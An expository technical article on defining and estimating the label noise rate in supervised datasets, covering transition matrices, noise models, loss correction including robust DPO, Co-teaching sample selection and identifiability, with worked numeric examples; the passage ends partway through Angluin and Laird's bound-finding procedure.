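# Estimating the noise rate of a labelled dataset when it is unknown

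## What is the noise rate of a labelled dataset?

A labelled dataset is a collection of examples, such as photographs, sentences or medical scans, each with a label that names its class. Supervised learning fits a model to these labelled examples so that the model can predict the class of new ones. People or automatic procedures assign the labels and get some wrong. The noise rate is the share of labels that are wrong.

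Researchers often get labels cheaply, by buying them from non-experts on crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or taking them from the text around an image on the web, and many of these labels are wrong. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020), a survey of training methods, gives a range of 8.0% to 38.5% for the noise rates reported in real datasets.

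A noise rate describes a particular set of labels, so the same examples can have very different noise rates depending on who labels them and how. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid three workers to relabel each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. They treated the original labels as correct. With one worker's label per image, 17% to 18% of labels were wrong. Taking a majority vote of the three reduced this to 9.03%, while deliberately choosing a wrong label wherever any worker gave one raised it to 40.21%. The noise rate also depends on the classes. On CIFAR-100, a related dataset, 40.20% of workers' labels were wrong for the 100 fine classes and 25.60% for the 20 broad groups.

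### The basic quantities

Each example has a clean label $Y$, the one it should have, and a noisy label $\tilde{Y}$, the one the dataset gives it. A noisy label in this sense may well be correct, though some papers, such as *Deep Learning Classification With Noisy Labels* (2020), call a label noisy only when it differs from the clean label. The noise rate is the probability that $\tilde{Y} \neq Y$ for an example picked at random.

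The transition matrix $T$ shows which classes people confuse, which that single number does not. Its entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an example of true class $i$ carries the label $j$, so each row adds up to one and the diagonal entries $T_{ii}$ are the chances of a correct label. The flip rate of class $i$ is $1 - T_{ii}$. Some papers, such as *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026), put the noisy label first, so readers have to swap rows and columns before comparing their matrices with others.

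To get from the matrix to the noise rate, one also needs the share $p_i$ of examples that truly belong to each class. Multiplying each class's share by its flip rate and adding up gives

$$\text{noise rate} = \sum_i p_i (1 - T_{ii}) = 1 - \sum_i p_i T_{ii}.$$

Suppose 70% of 1,000 photographs show dogs and 30% show cats, and the labellers mislabel 10% of the dogs and 40% of the cats.

| | Labelled "dog" | Labelled "cat" | Total |
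|---|---|---|---|
| Truly a dog | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Truly a cat | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

There are 70 + 120 = 190 wrong labels, a noise rate of 19%. The formula gives the same result, 1 − (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.19, because it weights each class by its share of the photographs. *CTRL* (2022), a paper on detecting label errors, leaves out these weights and defines a "noise level" as the sum of the off-diagonal entries divided by the number of classes. Here that is (0.1 + 0.4) / 2 = 25%, six percentage points above the share of labels that are actually wrong. The two figures always match when the classes are the same size.

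The columns of the table give the inverse flip rates, which are the probabilities that an example with a given noisy label truly belongs to another class. Of the 750 photographs labelled "dog", 120 are cats, which is 16%. Of the 250 labelled "cat", 70 are dogs, or 28%. The flip rates, by contrast, are 10% for dogs and 40% for cats. Checking examples that share a label measures the inverse flip rate, but many training methods require the flip rate, so confusing the two puts a wrong number into the method.

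With two classes, it is easy to convert between flip rates and inverse flip rates, using formulas from *Learning with Confident Examples* (Northcutt, Wu and Chuang, 2017). The inverse flip rate for the label "dog" is the flip rate of cats times the true share of cats, divided by the share of labels that read "dog". Here that is 0.4 × 0.3 / 0.75 = 0.16. The true shares can be worked out from the flip rates and the label counts. If 75% of the labels read "dog" and the flip rates are 10% for dogs and 40% for cats, the true share of dogs must be 70%, since 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75.

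One more quantity concerns individual examples. The noisy class posterior is the probability of each noisy label given the example's features, for instance the pixels of a photograph. If the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, then, as Song and colleagues write it,

$$P(\tilde{Y}=j \mid x) = \sum_i T_{ij}\, P(Y=i \mid x).$$

A photograph that certainly shows a dog has a 90% chance of the label "dog", and one that certainly shows a cat has a 40% chance of it. A photograph that is equally likely to show either has a 65% chance, halfway between the two. The noisy class posterior matters for estimation because it involves only the features and noisy labels in the dataset, so a classifier trained on the dataset can approximate it. The clean posterior on the right-hand side depends on the true labels, which the dataset does not contain.

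### Three models of how labels go wrong

The simplest model is symmetric noise, in which every class has the same flip rate and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. The flip rate therefore determines the whole transition matrix. A common case is a crowd worker who clicks at random to get paid, and *Countering Noisy Labels By Learning From Auxiliary Clean Labels* (2019) likewise describes the model as depicting spammers on crowdsourcing platforms.

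Careful workers make more patterned mistakes. They may mistake a truck in a blurry thumbnail for an automobile, but hardly ever for a frog. Class-conditional noise models this by letting the probability of each wrong label depend only on the true class, so a clear picture of a truck is as likely to be mislabelled as a blurry one. In the relabelled CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues found that trucks and automobiles swap labels in roughly 25% to 30% of cases, far more than other pairs, while most remaining confusions are rare and spread fairly evenly.

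Under instance-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label may also depend on the individual example. A radiologist is more likely to misread a faint shadow than an obvious tumour, even though both scans belong to the same class. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) explains that examples from different classes can look almost alike near the boundary between them, and that a human expert may find these especially hard to tell apart. Text can also be hard to label. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", where "that can talk" could describe either the bird or the cage.

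Each model contains the one before it as a special case. The most general is also the most realistic. Wei and colleagues compared their human labels with class-conditional noise, partly by statistical tests, and concluded that human errors depend on the instance. The noise rate is still well defined in this model, because it is the average of the individual error probabilities. If 900 sharp photographs each have a 2% chance of a wrong label and 100 blurred ones each have a 50% chance, the expected number of errors is 18 + 50 = 68, a noise rate of 6.8%. But the formula for the noisy class posterior with one fixed matrix $T$ no longer holds in general. Each example needs its own matrix, which makes estimation much harder.

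Many papers instead describe noise as "completely at random", "at random" or "not at random", terms borrowed from statistics on missing data. In *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025), these correspond to the three models above. Diochnos, however, classes instance-dependent noise as "at random" and reserves "not at random" for errors that an adversary chooses. The descriptive names are safer because papers use these terms differently.

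### Why "50% noise" can mean 45%

To test a method, researchers often take a dataset they trust and corrupt some of its labels at a known rate. For symmetric noise they follow one of two recipes. Both start by picking a share $\eta$ of the examples. In the first, each picked example gets a new label from the $C - 1$ wrong classes, so exactly the nominal share $\eta$ ends up wrong. In the second, the new label comes from all $C$ classes, and one time in $C$ the draw returns the true class. The share of wrong labels is then only

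$$\eta \, \frac{C-1}{C}.$$

If 50% of labels are redrawn uniformly from all classes, 45% of labels end up wrong with ten classes, 49.5% with 100 and 25% with two. An estimator that returns 45% on a ten-class benchmark with "50% noise" may therefore be right or five points off, depending on whether the 50% counts redrawn labels or wrong ones.

Both recipes are used today. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) uses the first. *DivideMix* (2020), a training method that later work often takes as a baseline, uses the second in its main experiments and reports results under the first in an appendix. At high noise levels, the task can be possible under one recipe and impossible under the other. With ten classes and 90% noise, the first recipe gives every class, including the true one, a 10% chance of being the label, so the labels carry no information. Under the second,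 81% of labels are wrong, but the true class is still the label 19% of the time, compared with 9% for each other class. *DivideMix* reached 76.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a nominal 90% noise, which would be hard to explain under the first recipe.

A paper's wording does not always show which recipe it uses. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *XMix*, describe symmetric noise as flipping a label to any other class, which suggests the first recipe, but their estimator puts the share of wrong labels at $\eta(C-1)/C$, which belongs to the second. The symbol $\eta$ does not settle the question either, since in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) it is the share of labels that end up wrong, and $p$ is the chance of a redraw. Checking the formula is more reliable, and counting the changed labels is better still.

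### When an example has no single right label

The definition of the noise rate assumes that each example has one clean label. This causes no trouble for a photograph of a truck, but when readers disagree about whether a comment is hateful, somebody has to decide what "wrong" means before anyone can count errors. Chew and colleagues distinguish the view that all annotators are trying to identify a single truth from the view that several readings are valid and each annotator can be right or wrong by their own reading. The problem also occurs with images, since Wei and colleagues found CIFAR-100 images for which more than one class is correct.

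*VariErr NLI* (2024) uses an explicit convention for what counts as an error. Four annotators judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other, and wrote an explanation for each label. In a second round they reviewed all the explanations, including their own. A label counts as an error only if everyone who explained it rejected their own explanations in that round. A label that its author still defends counts as legitimate variation, even if the other three annotators reject it. Adjudicating to a consensus would count some of those labels as errors, giving a higher noise rate for the same annotations.

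Annotators can disagree on many more examples than they mislabel. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of human preferences between pairs of AI answers. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and the analysis attributed fewer than a quarter of those disagreements to pure error. Treating every disagreement as an error would overstate the number of mislabelled examples more than fourfold.

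Ambiguity also makes it easy to confuse the noise rate with the Bayes error, or irreducible error, which is the lowest error rate any classifier could reach on a given kind of data. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) expresses it, for two classes, as the average over all examples of the probability of the less likely class. The Bayes error measures how uncertain the label remains once the features are known.

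Either the noise rate or the Bayes error can be zero while the other is not. Suppose a photographer correctly notes the species of each animal on the spot, but the pictures are so blurred that the best possible guess from them is right 60% of the time. The noise rate is zero, but the Bayes error is 40%. If instead two classes never look alike and each label is flipped with a probability of 10%, a perfect classifier would make no mistakes against the clean labels but would disagree with 10% of the noisy ones. The Bayes error measured on the noisy labels is then 10%, all of it due to label noise. Ushio and colleagues use a similar example. Real datasets have both ambiguous inputs and label noise, and whether the share of error due to each can be determined from the noisy labels alone is a separate problem.

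### Where an estimate can come from

The noise rate of a dataset can't be calculated directly when the clean labels are missing, so it has to be estimated from one of three sources. The first is the noisy dataset itself, which requires no further labelling. Northcutt and colleagues, for example, estimate flip rates using only the features and the given labels, but they have to make assumptions about how the errors arise. The second source is extra labels for the same examples, such as the three per image in the relabelled CIFAR-10, which also show how often annotators agree. The third is a sample checked by people. This is the source of the often-quoted noise rate of about 38% for Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing pictures from shopping websites.

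## Why do many training methods need the noise rate, and what happens if it is wrong?

Learning theory uses the noise rate to calculate how many training examples are enough. Loss correction uses it to change the penalty for a wrong prediction, and other methods use it to decide how many examples to drop or send back for checking. Whether it is safer to overestimate or underestimate the rate depends on the method.

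### How many examples are enough

In 1988 Dana Angluin and Philip Laird studied two-class problems with symmetric noise at a rate $\eta$ below one half. Diochnos proves their main result, starting from how often a classifier disagrees with the noisy labels. A classifier with true error rate $R$ disagrees with a label when the label is right and the classifier is wrong, or the other way round. Its disagreement rate is therefore

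$$(1-\eta)R + \eta(1-R) = \eta + R(1-2\eta).$$

A perfect classifier disagrees with a share $\eta$ of the labels. The noise doesn't change the ranking of classifiers, so it still makes sense to choose the one with the fewest disagreements. But it multiplies the differences between their error rates by $1-2\eta$. With 10% noise, a classifier that errs on 10% of examples disagrees with 18% of the labels, against 10% for a perfect one. With 40% noise the figures are 42% and 40%, so it takes many more examples to tell the two apart.

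Angluin and Laird's bound says how many. Suppose the learner chooses from a finite set $\mathcal{H}$ of classifiers, one of which is perfect, and picks the one with the fewest disagreements. Its true error rate will be below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of examples $m$ satisfies

$$m \geq \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2 (1-2\eta_b)^2} \ln\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}.$$

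Here $\eta_b$ is an assumed upper bound on the noise rate, used because $\eta$ is unknown. With 1,000 classifiers, $\varepsilon$ = 10% and $\delta$ = 5%, a bound of 0.1 requires about 3,300 examples. A bound of 0.4 requires about 53,000, which is 16 times as many.

The bound $\eta_b$ affects only the sample size, since the rule for choosing a classifier does not use it. A bound that is too high wastes labelling effort. A bound below the true noise rate is worse, because the sample may be too small for the guarantee to hold. Angluin and Laird also gave a procedure for finding a safe bound from the noisy labels.

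### Correcting the loss

Most modern classifiers learn by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly a prediction fits a label. A common one is the log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the label. Minimising it on a noisy dataset teaches the model to predict the noisy labels. Loss correction changes the loss so that training on noisy labels leads, on average, to the same model as ordinary training on clean ones. Such methods assume that the transition probabilities are known, as Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Label Noise*.

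Natarajan and colleagues published a two-class version in 2013. In the earlier example of dog and cat photographs, let $\rho_{dog}$ and $\rho_{cat}$ be the flip rates, and let $\ell_{dog}$ and $\ell_{cat}$ be the ordinary losses that a prediction would have under each label. When the noisy label is "dog", the corrected loss is

$$\tilde{\ell}_{dog} = \frac{(1-\rho_{cat})\,\ell_{dog} - \rho_{dog}\,\ell_{cat}}{1-\rho_{dog}-\rho_{cat}},$$

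and swapping the two classes gives the formula for "cat". With the flip rates of that example, 10% for dogs and 40% for cats, this becomes

$$\tilde{\ell}_{dog} = 1.2\,\ell_{dog} - 0.2\,\ell_{cat}, \qquad \tilde{\ell}_{cat} = 1.8\,\ell_{cat} - 0.8\,\ell_{dog}.$$

A true dog gets the label "dog" 90% of the time and "cat" 10% of the time, so its average corrected loss is $0.9\,\tilde{\ell}_{dog} + 0.1\,\tilde{\ell}_{cat}$. The $\ell_{cat}$ terms cancel, leaving $\ell_{dog}$. The same happens for a true cat, so the label errors have no effect on average.

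Patrini and colleagues described two corrections for any number of classes in 2017. Their backward correction multiplies the list of losses, one per class, by the inverse of the transition matrix, $\tilde{\ell} = T^{-1}\ell$. With two classes this is the same as the formula above. Their forward correction changes the prediction instead. The model outputs a probability $p_i$ for each clean class, the matrix converts these into probabilities of noisy labels, and the loss compares the result with the label $j$ in the dataset:

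$$\ell_{forward} = -\log \sum_i T_{ij}\, p_i.$$

After training, the user sets the matrix aside and keeps the clean probabilities $p_i$.

Wrong flip rates can distort the probabilities a model learns. Suppose photographs of a certain kind get the label "dog" 65% of the time. With the right flip rates, a model that fits the noisy labels perfectly gives them a (0.65 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.1 − 0.4) = 50% chance of showing a dog. If the user assumes a flip rate of 10% for both classes, the model gives them a (0.65 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1 − 0.1) = 69% chance instead.

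The mistake also changes the model's decisions. With the assumed rates, the model predicts "dog" for a photograph whenever more than half of the labels for photographs like it would be "dog". But when exactly half would be "dog", the photograph has only a (0.5 − 0.4) / 0.5 = 20% chance of showing a dog. The model therefore predicts "dog" for every photograph whose true chance of showing a dog is between 20% and 50%, even though "cat" is the better guess.

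The correct cut-off is the share of "dog" labels at which both animals are equally likely. A little algebra puts it at

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\rho_{cat}-\rho_{dog}}{2},$$

or 65% in this example. Only the difference between the flip rates matters here. Assuming 5% and 35% would give the right cut-off even though both values are wrong, while assuming any two equal rates gives 50%, the same as no correction at all. The overall noise rate, 19% in this example, is therefore not enough for loss correction. It needs the flip rate of each class.

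Accuracy can depend heavily on the matrix, as experiments by Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) show in *Co-teaching*. They tested forward correction with a matrix estimated from an ordinary network's predictions. On CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise, the correction raised accuracy from 76.25% to 84.55%. With 45% "pair" noise, in which all mislabelled examples of a class get the same wrong label, it lowered accuracy from 49.50% to 6.61%.

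An accuracy of 6.61% is worse than random guessing among ten classes. Under this noise, 55% of a class's labels are correct and 45% name one particular other class, so a modest error in the matrix can make the wrong class look like the true one, which would explain the low accuracy. Han and colleagues also attribute it to the method's reliance on a correct matrix, but they did not run the method with the true matrix, so other weaknesses may have contributed.

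### Preference labels for language models

Developers also use loss correction to train language models on human preferences. The data consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label marking the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common training method, raises the probability of the answer labelled better relative to the other. If the label is wrong, training pushes the model towards the worse answer.

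Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every preference has the same probability $\rho$ of being flipped. Let $\ell_{label}$ be the DPO loss for the preference as labelled and $\ell_{reverse}$ the loss for the opposite preference. Their corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\ell_{label} - \rho\,\ell_{reverse}}{1-2\rho},$$

which is the two-class formula with equal flip rates. Their theory assumes that $\rho$ is known. In practice they tune it by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that does best on data held out from training.

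The effect of a wrong value is easy to work out. If the true flip rate is $\rho$ and the user enters $\hat{\rho}$, the average corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-\rho-\hat{\rho})\,\ell_{right} + (\rho-\hat{\rho})\,\ell_{wrong}}{1-2\hat{\rho}},$$

where $\ell_{right}$ is the loss for the true preference and $\ell_{wrong}$ the loss for its opposite. For a true flip rate of 20%, this gives the following weights.

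| Flip rate entered | Weight on the true preference | Weight on its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 30% | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| 40% | 2.00 | −1.00 |

Entering a noise rate of 10% has the same effect as training on data with 12.5% flipped labels, which is still better than 20%. Entering 30% gives the opposite preference a negative weight, so the average loss falls as $\ell_{wrong}$ grows. Because the log loss has no upper limit, the model can keep lowering the average by becoming more confident, unless something else stops it. Overestimating the noise rate is therefore riskier here than underestimating it, although it was the safe mistake in Angluin and Laird's bound.

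Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method by training GPT-2 large, a small language model, to write positive film reviews. They flipped 40% of the preference labels and scored the resulting reviews with a separate sentiment model. After 1,000 training steps, the corrected loss gave an average score of 0.99, as high as ordinary DPO on clean labels. Ordinary DPO on the noisy labels scored 0.88. Conservative DPO, an older variant, scored 0.83, lower than ordinary DPO even though it also uses a flip rate. It adds the loss for the reverse preference, whereas the corrected loss subtracts it.

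Even a perfect correction cannot recover the information lost to label errors. Chowdhury and colleagues' bounds imply that robust DPO needs roughly $1/(1-2\rho)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO needs on clean data, where $\rho$ is the flip rate. At a flip rate of 40%, that is 25 times as many. The same factor appears in Angluin and Laird's bound.

A single flip rate also treats easy and hard comparisons alike. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) replaces it with a separate flip probability for each pair. Pairs with a flip probability of one half drop out of training, and for pairs above one half, the training direction can reverse. This is more realistic, but it requires an estimate for every pair instead of one for the whole dataset.

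### Choosing which examples to train on

Neural networks tend to learn correctly labelled examples first and memorise wrong labels later. Small-loss selection therefore treats the examples that a network fits most easily as correctly labelled. The user has to decide how many examples to keep, and can base this on the noise rate. If 30% of the labels are wrong, for example, the user might keep 70% of the examples.

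Co-teaching, the method of Han and colleagues, trains two networks side by side. For every small batch of examples, each network selects those on which its own loss is lowest and passes them to the other network to learn from. The exchange makes it less likely that a network will reinforce its own mistakes. The share of each batch that the networks keep in epoch $T$, the $T$-th pass through the data, is

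$$R(T) = 1 - \tau \cdot \min\left(\frac{T}{T_k},\, 1\right).$$

The networks keep almost all of each batch at first, because they have not yet begun to memorise wrong labels. The share they drop rises to $\tau$ by epoch $T_k$ and then stays there. Han and colleagues set $T_k$ to 10 and $\tau$ to the true noise rate, which they knew because they had injected the noise. With 50% noise, the networks kept 75% of each batch in epoch 5 and 50% from epoch 10. For datasets whose noise rate is unknown, Han and colleagues say only that the rate can be inferred using validation sets, and cite two earlier methods.

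Han and colleagues also tested what happens when $\tau$ differs from the true noise rate. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they varied $\tau$ from 0.5 to 1.5 times the true rate. The table shows the resulting test accuracy.

| Injected noise | 0.5 × true rate | 0.75 × | True rate | 1.25 × | 1.5 × |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair, 45% | 66.74% | 77.86% | 87.63% | 97.89% | 69.47% |
| Symmetric, 50% | 75.89% | 82.00% | 91.32% | 98.62% | 79.43% |
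| Symmetric, 20% | 94.94% | 96.25% | 97.25% | 98.90% | 99.39% |

Setting $\tau$ too low always reduced accuracy. At the two higher noise levels, a value 11 to 13 percentage points below the true rate reduced accuracy by 9 to 10 points. At 20% noise, a value five points too low reduced it by only one point. An error in the noise rate therefore matters most on the noisiest datasets.

More surprisingly, the true rate was never the best setting. This is probably because the loss separates right from wrong labels imperfectly, so some wrong labels remain after the networks drop a share of examples equal to the noise rate. Dropping somewhat more removes many of them. But when the noise rate is 50% and the setting is 1.5 times that, the networks discard three quarters of every batch, which Han and colleagues suggest leaves too little training data. MNIST is easy enough that a network can do well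 with few examples, so dropping too much might do damage sooner on harder data. The paper reports this test only for MNIST.

How quickly the networks reached the final share mattered much less. Han and colleagues tried nine schedules with 45% pair noise, and accuracy was between 87.29% and 88.43% in eight of them. The ninth reached only 75.56%, although it was neither the fastest nor the slowest.

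More recent methods don't always need the noise rate, but they can still benefit from it. DivideMix, for example, separates clean from noisy examples by fitting two overlapping bell curves to their losses. *Instance-dependent Noisy-label Learning with Graphical Model Based Noise-rate Estimation* (Garg, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) replaced this step with a fixed cut-off based on the true noise rate. On CIFAR-100 with injected instance-dependent noise, this raised accuracy from 76.33% to 78.14% at 30% noise and from 58.61% to 64.44% at 50% noise.

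Garg and colleagues then used a noise rate estimated during training, by fitting it together with the classifier. At 50% noise, they estimated 53% and reached 64.02% accuracy; at 30% noise, they estimated 34% and reached 77.21%. Although the estimates were three and four points too high, they still brought most of the benefit at 50% noise and about half at 30%. When Garg and colleagues trained the same combined model but left the estimated rate out of the selection step, accuracy fell slightly below that of the original DivideMix, so the gain came from the rate and not from the rest of their model.

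The gains varied on real datasets. Garg and colleagues added their estimate to two methods on a set of small web images with noise rates of 40% to 80%, and accuracy rose by 2.0 to 4.4 points. When one of these methods started from a network that had already learned from the images without labels, the gain was only 0.4 to 1.9 points. On Clothing1M, four methods gained between 0.07 and 0.13 points, which could be due to chance. Garg and colleagues leave it to future work to explain why some methods gain more than others. Some methods may gain less because their own way of splitting the data already comes close to the right share.

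### How many labels to flag as errors

Some users want to find and correct the wrong labels. Detection methods usually rank labels from most to least suspicious, but the ranking does not show where to stop flagging. In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) flag a share of the dataset equal to the true noise rate, then measure the share of errors each method missed. Because the number of flagged labels equals the number of errors, each missed error means that one correct label was flagged in its place.

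A user who relies on a wrong noise rate will flag too few or too many labels. Suppose 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong. If the user believes the noise rate is 15% and flags 150 labels, even a perfect detector misses 50 errors, a quarter of the total. If the user believes it is 25% and flags 250, at least 50 of the flagged labels are correct. These extra flags do little harm when people check each flagged label, since they can leave the correct ones alone, but they do more harm when a program deletes or replaces the flagged labels automatically.

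Someone can know how many labels are wrong without knowing which ones. In the benchmark, the best method for each dataset still missed 12.6% of the errors in the noisiest version of the relabelled CIFAR-10 and 23.4% in the majority-vote version. It missed 28.4% in the part of Clothing1M with checked labels, and 33.1% in Food-101N, a set of food photographs. In the Clothing1M sample, 38.26% of the labels were wrong, so about 11% of all its labels would remain wrong even if experts corrected every error the method flagged.

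These results are also better than a user should expect, because the true noise rate is normally unknown. Pickler and colleagues gave CTRL, the error-detection method mentioned earlier, the true rate in place of one of its settings, and describe this as a best case that is unavailable in practice. CTRL's results were still inconsistent across datasets.

### Training without a noise rate

A wrong noise rate can do so much damage that it may be better to use none. The simplest way to do this is to train as if all the labels were correct. Zhu and colleagues argue that this is close to the best possible approach when all we know about the noise is how much information it leaves in the labels.

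They measure this information separately for each example. With two classes, their measure compares how far the noisy and the clean class probabilities lie from one half:

$$\frac{P(\tilde{Y}=1 \mid x) - \tfrac12}{P(Y=1 \mid x) - \tfrac12}.$$

If the two probabilities fall on opposite sides of one half, the measure is zero, because the most likely noisy label is then the wrong answer. In the earlier example, a photograph that certainly shows a dog scores (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8, and one that certainly shows a cat scores 0.2. A photograph with a 30% chance of showing a dog gets the label "dog" 55% of the time, so it scores zero.

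Suppose a share $s$ of the examples falls below some chosen score. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that uses only the noisy labels has an error rate at least $s(K-1)/K$ above that of the best possible classifier, where $K$ is the number of classes. Training as if there were no noise adds at most $s$. Both bounds also contain a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. With ten classes, the bounds are otherwise $0.9s$ and $s$, so no other method can do much better in the worst case. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, had reached a similar conclusion for two classes.

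This is consistent with the case for loss correction. The worst case covers every noise pattern that leaves the same amount of information in the labels, and Zhu and colleagues state that their limits hold only without additional assumptions, such as known flip rates. From the flip rates, the user can work out that the cut-off for dogs is 65%, which corrects the results for exactly those photographs that score zero. Someone who knows the flip rates can therefore do better than someone who ignores the noise, but someone who guesses them badly may do worse.

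Zhu and colleagues also work out when ignoring the noise does no harm, given enough data. If the classes never overlap, the true class only has to be the most likely label for every example. With ten classes, this is possible at any noise rate below 90%. If the classes may overlap in any way, the wrong labels must also be spread evenly over the other classes, although the noise rate may vary between examples. Human errors are not spread evenly, but they may still do limited harm. In the noisiest version of the relabelled CIFAR-10, 40.21% of the labels are wrong, yet Zhu and colleagues estimate that the most likely noisy label is wrong for at most about 4% of images.

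But these results assume a model that learns the general pattern in the labels, and large neural networks can memorise individual labels instead. In Han and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary network's accuracy on MNIST fell from 94.05% at 20% symmetric noise to 66.05% at 50%, although in theory training with ten classes can tolerate almost 90% noise. Zhu and colleagues agree that simply training a deep network on noisy labels often does much worse than using specialised methods.

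Zhu and colleagues' solution is to train only a simple linear classifier on the noisy labels, so that most of the network never learns from them. The classifier uses image features from DINOv2, a large model that learned from images without labels. On CIFAR-100 with human labels it reached 83.17% accuracy, compared with 73.79% for the best of four leading methods. It also came first on four of the five versions of the relabelled CIFAR-10. On the noisiest version it reached 95.71%, behind the 96.34% of ProMix, one of those four methods. Much of this success probably comes from DINOv2, since they find that the quality of the features determines the accuracy. The approach suits tasks for which good features already exist, and it is less promising where the whole network has to learn from the noisy labels.

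Another option is a loss that does not need the flip rates. Liu and Guo (2019), in *Peer Loss Functions*, take the ordinary loss on an example and subtract the loss for a randomly chosen prediction paired with a randomly chosen label. With two classes and class-conditional noise, label errors add the same amount to both terms on average, so that amount cancels. The expected difference is then its value on clean labels multiplied by $1-\rho_1-\rho_2$, where $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the two flip rates. This factor does not change which classifier is best, as long as the flip rates add up to less than one.

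As a side effect, the subtraction rewards predictions that differ from the random labels. The classifier that minimises the peer loss is still the most accurate one when both classes are equally common, but it may not be when one class is much more common. The method also relies on class-conditional noise, so the cancellation can fail if some examples are harder to label than others.

A third option is to let the training process set the number. Schäfer, Kälber and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header*, found Co-teaching's fixed schedule suboptimal when the noise rate is unknown. In their version, the share of each batch to drop depends on how often the two networks disagree:

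$$\min(0.1 + 0.2 \times \text{share of disagreements},\; 0.5).$$

If the networks disagree on 30% of a batch, they drop 16% of it. They would drop 10% if they agreed on every example and 30% if they disagreed on every example, so the upper limit of 50% never applies. The formula doesn't take the noise rate as an input, but its constants still contain a guess about that rate. Dropping 10% to 30% is reasonable for the noise rates of 1% to 15% that Schäfer and colleagues study. At 45% noise it would be far too little, judging by Han and colleagues' test.

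In preference training, *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) similarly replaces the flip rate with a setting called $\beta'$, which controls how much weight each pair of answers gets in training. The default of 1.0 worked well in the paper's experiments, but other datasets and tasks may need a different value. The user then has to search for a good $\beta'$ instead of a good flip rate.

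## Can the noise rate be worked out from noisy labels alone?

The noise rate cannot be worked out from noisy labels alone unless we add assumptions. Wrong labels and ambiguous examples can produce the same data, so several noise rates may fit a dataset equally well, however large it is. A quantity is identifiable if only one value of it is consistent with the distribution of the observable data and the stated assumptions. Several assumptions make the noise rate identifiable, but some do so by treating all ambiguity as noise.

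### One dataset, many noise rates

Suppose a dataset has two groups of equal size, the examples within each group have identical features, and the label noise is symmetric with flip rate $e$. In the first group 80% of the examples are labelled "positive", and in the second 20% are. If a share $q$ of a group is truly positive, the share labelled "positive" is $e + (1-2e)q$. The following combinations of $e$ and the two groups' values of $q$ all produce these percentages of positive labels.

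| Flip rate | Truly positive in the first group | Truly positive in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 0% |

In the first row every label is correct and the groups are mixed. In the last row the groups are pure and one label in five is wrong. Every flip rate in between fits too. More data would not help, because the example already assumes we know the 80% and 20% exactly.

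A flip rate slightly above 0.2 does not fit, because more than 100% of the first group would have to be positive. A flip rate of 0.8 does fit if the two classes are swapped. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2023), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, count solutions that differ only by such a swap as one, and note that assuming a noise rate below 50% excludes the unwanted version.

The noisy labels set an upper limit on the noise rate if, for every example, the correct label is at least as likely as any particular wrong one. Among examples with the same features, the share of correct labels is then at least the share of the most common label. The noise rate therefore cannot exceed the lowest rate at which any classifier could disagree with the noisy labels, which is 20% here.

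Many estimators assume that some examples belong to their class with certainty. Only the last row of the table satisfies this assumption, so these estimators return the largest noise rate that fits. If the first row is true, the dataset has no wrong labels, but they estimate a noise rate of 20%.

### Assuming a perfect classifier

Under symmetric noise, a perfect classifier disagrees with the labels exactly as often as the labels are wrong, and any other classifier disagrees more often. So if the classifiers considered include a perfect one, the lowest disagreement rate among them equals the noise rate. Diochnos points out that, with enough data, one can estimate the noise rate from how often the best classifier disagrees with the labels.

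This assumption rules out ambiguous examples and sets of classifiers too simple to contain the right one. If the best available classifier makes mistakes, the lowest disagreement is higher than the noise rate. A very flexible classifier can make the estimate too low. For example, a network that has memorised its training labels disagrees with none of them, which would give an estimate of zero. More flexible classifiers therefore need a larger sample.

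Angluin and Laird's procedure for finding a safe upper bound $\eta_b$ relies on the same assumption. It tries the guesses 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and so on, each halving the remaining distance to 0.5. In round $r$ it works as follows:

1. Draw a new sample, large enough that every classifier's observed disagreement is very likely to lie within $1/2^{r+2}$ of its true value.
2. Find the lowest disagreement of any classifier on this sample.
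3. If it is below the guess minus $1/2^{r+2}$, return the guess. Otherwise move on to the next one.

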